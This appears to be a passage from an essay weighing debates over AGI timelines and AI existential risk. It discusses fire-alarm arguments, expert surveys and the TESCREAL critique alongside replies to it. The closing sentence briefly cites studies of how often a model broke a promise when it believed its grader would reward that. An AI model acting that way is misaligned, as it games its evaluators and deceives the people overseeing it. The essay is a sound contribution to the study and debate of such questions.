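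With a 2 per cent chance each year, as with the die, the average wait is fifty years, but the chance of arrival within ten years is 18 per cent. "Fifty years" is therefore little comfort, though people tend to hear it as a promise that nothing will happen for most of that time.

Yudkowsky also cited a survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2017, as a sign that they had not thought about timing. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation could be automated, and they gave an even chance within 121 years. Katja Grace, who led the survey, confirmed in the comments that the second group had first given dates for several individual jobs, including one they expected to be automated especially late. To be consistent, they may have given an even later date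 for all occupations. The gap is still large, but the order of the questions probably explains some of it.

Grace (2021) later disputed the comparison with fire alarms. She described films of people who sat through a ringing alarm and waited for instructions. In her view, people usually respond to danger without any single decisive signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and some brave individuals speak early and accept the embarrassment. Social pressure slows this process but does not stop it. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, LessWrong's discussion of her essay, replied that if alarms are rare for most risks, that is bad, because nobody has set up a way of agreeing when to act.

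The change between 2009 and 2015 looks more like Grace's description. No single event convinced the field. Perception improved, Russell and Selman spoke up, and a book and a conference made the subject less embarrassing. The change has continued since. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that as late as 2021 estimates of the time to transformative AI were usually decades, and that by 2024 many were below ten years. The calm of 2009 is also hard to blame mainly on people watching each other in a group, because many of the experts Kruel questioned separately by email were just as calm.

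Yudkowsky was right that people would dispute the signs of imminent AGI. In 2020, Etzioni proposed some signs, which he called canaries, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Six years later, Brooks argued that Waymo's cars still did not really drive themselves. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other tasks once proposed as signs, among them playing Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems achieved them, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was close.

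In 2017 Yudkowsky also imagined sceptics shortly before AGI pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still argue about AGI. But he had expected that worrying about AGI would remain embarrassing until very near the end. By 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories were publicly warning of extinction, and more than three years later AGI in the full sense has not arrived. Nobody can yet say whether 2023 was "very near the end", because nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

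The 2009 panel is only one case, chosen because of what came next. If AAAI had held similar panels in 1979, 1989 and 1999, each could have said that there was no urgency, and nothing in the following ten years would have proved it wrong. On that rough count, experts' lack of concern was a good guide to the next decade three times out of four. That is good enough for planning a research career, but poor reassurance about something that might kill everyone. The panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion have not been refuted either, since none has occurred. The field's expectation of how fast it would move did prove wrong, after about five years.

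### Does it matter where the worry came from?

Some critics think the history discredits the worry altogether. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced today's pursuit of AGI, and the fear of it, to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They link these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics through a shared ambition to produce improved human beings. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces a special issue of the same journal. The issue's editors argued that a small group of rich industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in print.

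According to Häggström, Torres concludes that people who now want to slow AI down cannot be trusted, because they come from the same tradition as those who want to speed it up and will join them as soon as they think AI is safe.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that the tradition shaped the central concepts. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A peaceful, fair society that stopped developing technology would therefore count as a catastrophe, a judgement that makes sense only to someone who already wants a transhuman future. Grba also mentions a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023. Grba argues that warnings about extinction suit large AI companies by making them look responsible and by supporting licensing rules that would keep out smaller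 rivals.

Much of this is historically accurate. Many of the early writers met on a transhumanist mailing list, and the Singularity Institute began as a project to build the kind of machine it later warned about. Häggström, who rejects the critics' conclusion, concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories speak of safety while racing ahead. The point about Bostrom's definition is also fair, but it matters less for AI than for his wider philosophy, because people can object to being killed by a machine without having any interest in a transhuman future.

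The origin of an idea, such as the paperclip argument, does not settle whether it is true. Häggström responds to the common complaint that the danger is science fiction by pointing out that a 1969 moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, and so would GPT-4 as late as 2017. He finds that critics in AI ethics rarely say which step of the argument for existential risk is wrong. Grba does, writing that superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate predictions of it against earlier cases. But this objection applies equally to a confident prediction that superintelligence is centuries away.

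Most readers have to take a forecast on trust, so its source does matter. Somebody who longs for the Singularity has a motive to believe that it is near, so Yudkowsky's early dates deserved extra suspicion. By the same test, Russell and Selman deserve more weight, because they had spent their careers in AI and had good reason to resent the suggestion that it was dangerous. Their views were not entirely independent, since Russell used Bostrom's paperclip example when he spoke to GiveWell, but they had judged for themselves how fast the field was moving.

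Sceptics have interests too. Ng was selling AI products when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, and Brooks runs a company whose robots compete for attention with the humanoids he criticises. Häggström speculates that AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because of habit and political outlook. That would explain their belief without refuting it, and the same is true of Gebru and Torres's explanation of his. A reader who trusts none of these people can still check claims that do not depend on anyone's motives, such as how often a model broke its promise when it believed its grader would reward it.
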